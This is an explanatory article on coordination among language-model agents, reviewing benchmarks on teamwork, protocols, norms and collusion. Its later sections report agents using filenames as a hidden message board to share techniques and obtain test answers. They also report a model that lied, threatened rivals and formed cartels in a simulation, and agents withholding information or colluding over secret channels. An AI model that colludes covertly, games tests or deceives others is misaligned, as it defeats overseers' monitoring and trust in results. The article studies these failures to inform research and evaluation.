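According to the report, agents need more than a channel for messages to coordinate. They must also recognise that something needs coordinating. They may need a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, which people can impose or the agents can invent. And they must connect the same words to the same actions. Otherwise, two agents might agree to "save the file" even though one agent's software overwrites the shared copy and the other's creates a new one.

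*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested how much a communication channel achieves by itself. The benchmark contains 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features are compatible but usually require changes to overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. The experimenters then merge the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. Neither agent gains if the other fails, so this is close to a common-interest setting.

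Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply a smaller decline, to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

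Messages made up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions. They reduced merge conflicts in four of the five models but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. The agents were fairly good at dividing up lines of code. One pair divided them correctly and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use. Planning early helped avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of the others.

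The way a team is organised can make a large difference. *Relic* (2026) describes a framework for lasting teams of agents. On 47 tasks from the same benchmark, all run with Claude Opus 4.6, the paper reports 26 successes for a single agent, 13 for an ordinary pair and 28 for a pair using the framework. Ordinary pairs still succeeded only half as often as one agent, even though Opus 4.6 is newer than the models Khatua and colleagues tested. The framework's advantage over ordinary pairs is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the single agent is only two tasks. On the full benchmark, excluding broken tasks, pairs using the framework succeeded 79.1% of the time.

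### Where conversations break down

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked more closely at what goes wrong when two agents talk. In this August 2026 study, 11 models attempted 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a path through a grid. The puzzles were easy for one agent with all the information. In the paired version, each agent received part of the information, and the two could talk for up to 50 exchanges. The collaboration tax is the resulting loss,

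tax = s_solo − s_pair,

where each s is an average score between 0 and 1.

Most failed pairs made more than one of four errors: stating a fact that neither agent had been given, not asking each other for facts they lacked, deciding before combining what they knew, and accepting the other agent's answer without reworking it. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each error to the agents' prompts. Together, the four instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). Without the instruction to rework the other agent's answer, they recovered only about 10%.

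In Sun and colleagues' tests, the weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs, and the strongest lost much less. This supports Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will decrease as models become more capable. Sun and colleagues describe the trend as unbroken, but their main chart ranks the models by the size of the loss, so the evidence is stronger for the broad pattern than for the exact order. They also tested only pairs, on artificial puzzles.

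General advice on teamwork seems less dependable than instructions aimed at specific errors. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) told agents to maintain a shared understanding and keep track of their teammates. In a trading game, this advice raised the share of offers that Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents accepted from 37% to 67% and slightly increased their earnings. When the agents couldn't see one another's progress, the same advice lowered their average earnings from 335 to 258. Each agent kept its own earnings, so the game also involved some conflict of interest.

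### Explicit rules and payments for sharing

Yadav and colleagues tested three changes to their information-sharing game, in which several models had fallen far short of the optimum although sharing was free. The first was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit each task as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information it truthfully shared. The third hid other agents' earnings, public messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts, in case comparisons were making the agents competitive. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the optimum, calculated from the changes they report.

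| Model | Ordinary game | Explicit protocol | Payment for sharing | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

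The protocol raised every model's score, but none scored much above 80%. Payment nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with signs that it had been withholding information. Hiding earnings helped some models but hurt Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because it had used them to coordinate.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence, while payments help models that can cooperate but don't. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this division. It was competent, having reached 95% of the optimum when the system granted all its requests, yet the protocol helped it more than payment did. The protocol includes an order to share, so it can correct either problem, and a developer who only wants the team to work may not need to know which problem the team has.

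### Norms and conventions

Agents that can't talk can still coordinate if they already share a norm or convention. People can design norms, as legislators do with traffic rules, or norms can emerge as agents adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues say that a designed norm should be easy to recognise, possible to enforce and good for the group. They want researchers to study how robust emergent norms are and whether these norms are compatible with those that arise elsewhere. In the emergency-vehicle experiment, for example, two driving rules that each made sense in their own country clashed when used on the same road.

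The report's two main examples predate agents built on language models. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied "silly rules", such as some dress codes, which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. They found that these rules can help a group adapt and cope with uncertainty. Members get more chances to see whether others punish violations, so they can learn, without losing much, whether the group is likely to enforce the rules that matter. In 2020, Raphael Köster and colleagues showed that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, could establish conventions and switch between them, and that they even compromised on their own objectives when coordination required it. However, these agents had time to learn together, which agents meeting for the first time would not have.

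Hayler and colleagues developed coordination-friendly definitions for language models that interact with unfamiliar models. Such a definition is a short text of general principles that independent developers agree to give their agents. It doesn't set specific conventions, such as what a signal means or which side of the road to use. The version they wrote by hand tells an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, the agent checks whether a different signal would have worked equally well, or whether two players could swap roles.

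Agents in the Cat and Dog game stopped guessing what the light meant and consistently took the safe reward of 5 when their prompts included this text. The principle helps in this game even if only one player follows it. If Alice removes the wall, Bob sees the animal whatever his prompt says. If Alice uses the light and only Bob follows the principle, he declines to guess and the pair earns 0.5, while strangers who interpret the light at random average 0.

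The definition reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less with agents that write a complete program in advance instead of choosing each move as they play. These programs often relied on alphabetical order, which seems a natural rule but depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

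The text can also make agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option even in games where partners had time to develop a convention. Always removing the wall in the ten-round version of Cat and Dog would give up half the best possible reward. Hayler and colleagues prefer cautious agents to ones that risk choosing incompatible conventions. That preference makes sense for cars, but less so for tasks where a mistake does little harm and the agents can learn from it.

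Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better definition by proposing and testing many candidates. The resulting definition is about a third as long as the handwritten one and tells agents to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several interpretations their partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten one did, and brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together. Developers would still have to agree on a text, but they could do so once instead of negotiating every convention separately.

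### Modelling other agents

Without messages or a shared convention, an agent has to predict what its partner will do. Suppose a driver correctly estimates that the other driver will choose left with probability q. Choosing left then succeeds with probability q and choosing right with probability 1 − q, so the driver's best chance of coordinating is max(q, 1 − q). This is 0.5 if the other driver is equally likely to choose either side, and approaches 1 as the other driver's choice becomes certain. But the other driver may be making the same calculation, in which case each has to predict the other's prediction.

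Agents can find it hard to coordinate even when they can talk. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and attributed 26% of the failures to poor communication and 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised. In the remaining 42%, one agent had clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. They suspect that training is partly responsible, because it teaches models to be wary of claims they can't check, and an agent that can't see its partner's copy of the code has to rely on such claims. Some successful pairs made coordination easier by agreeing on exact line numbers or by both confirming who would do what, but this was rare.

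Building agents on the same model doesn't reliably prevent miscoordination, though Hammond and colleagues think it may make partners easier to predict. The CooperBench pairs ran the same model and still overlooked each other's work, and GPT-5.2 played worse after Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy. Agents built on one model can also share flaws and fail at the same time, so elsewhere in the report Hammond and colleagues recommend a more diverse set of models. Developers may therefore have to give up some predictability to make a system more robust.

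The report also proposes testing agents with many kinds of partner, including malicious ones, since an agent that works well with similar agents may not work well with others. Sun and colleagues tried a few mixed pairs. When paired with copies of themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.87 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.35. Together they averaged 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61, so the stronger model made up for much of the other's weakness. Tests across companies are harder to arrange because developers want to protect commercial secrets, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help. In August 2026, Anderson found that developers' published model reports contained hardly any multi-agent tests.

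The report also proposes infrastructure for undoing agents' actions. If two drivers who each choose a side of the road at random could notice a mismatch, reverse it and try again, they would need two attempts on average. Ten drivers would need 512, because each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^9. Undoing mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for a convention in large groups, and a crash can't be undone. The approach suits software better, since programmers already keep earlier versions of their code.

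### The risk of unwanted cooperation

Training agents to work together may also lead them to cooperate when people want them to act independently. Anderson raised this concern after OpenAI described how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to take cybersecurity tests separately, but they used filenames in an internal software system as a hidden message board, shared techniques and tried to obtain the answers. One agent reasoned that it should continue because the others were doing the same.

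According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that one important cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent. Anderson argues that large-scale collusion becomes more likely if such training makes agents readily abandon their own task for one the group assigns. Limits on conversation length may also encourage messages that people find harder to monitor. The evidence for the role of training is tentative. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse, and it is unclear how much safety training the models had received.

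Ordinary rewards can also encourage unwanted cooperation. In a game described in *PROVE* (2026), one agent must accept or reject another's work, sometimes without evidence that it is correct. Suppose the work is correct with probability p. Accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it isn't, where λ is an extra penalty for letting an error through. Rejecting earns −1 if the work is correct and 1 if it isn't. Accepting then has the higher expected reward whenever

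p > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ).

With no extra penalty, an agent does better by accepting any work that is more likely right than wrong. If the other agent is right 90% of the time, the penalty λ must exceed 16 before rejecting is the better choice. The more reliable the partner, the harder it is to make an agent ask for evidence by penalising errors alone. Sun and colleagues' instruction to rework answers addresses a similar habit. *PROVE* calls accepting work without evidence collusion, which fits Hammond and colleagues' usage if people wanted the second agent to act as an independent check. If both agents shared the goal of finding the right answer but failed to pool their evidence, miscoordination would be the better term.

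In the same post, Anderson also warns against treating collusion as the only failure to avoid. Agents rewarded for their individual contribution to a team may claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody else can take credit for it. Agents trained in competition may become exploitative. Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Cartels are a form of collusion, so avoiding cooperative training doesn't necessarily prevent it.

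A test of both risks would give the same agents two kinds of task, before and after cooperative training. On tasks where people want cooperation, it would measure how far the team falls short of the best joint payoff. On tasks the agents are meant to do independently, it would measure how often they coordinate anyway, and how often they drop their own assignments because the group asks them to. The independent tasks would need to include an opportunity to collude, such as an unmonitored message board.

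*Colosseum* (2026) provides part of such a test. It gives some agents in a cooperative task a secret channel and measures how far the group's joint payoff falls below the cooperative optimum. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude, but agents often planned to collude in their messages and then didn't act on the plan, so judging by messages alone would overstate the problem. The loss in payoff is also ambiguous on its own, because miscoordination lowers the payoff too. The same agents should therefore also do the task without the secret channel, to help separate the two causes. Comparing agents with and without cooperative training in this way could show whether the training improves teamwork without making collusion more common, at least on the tasks tested.
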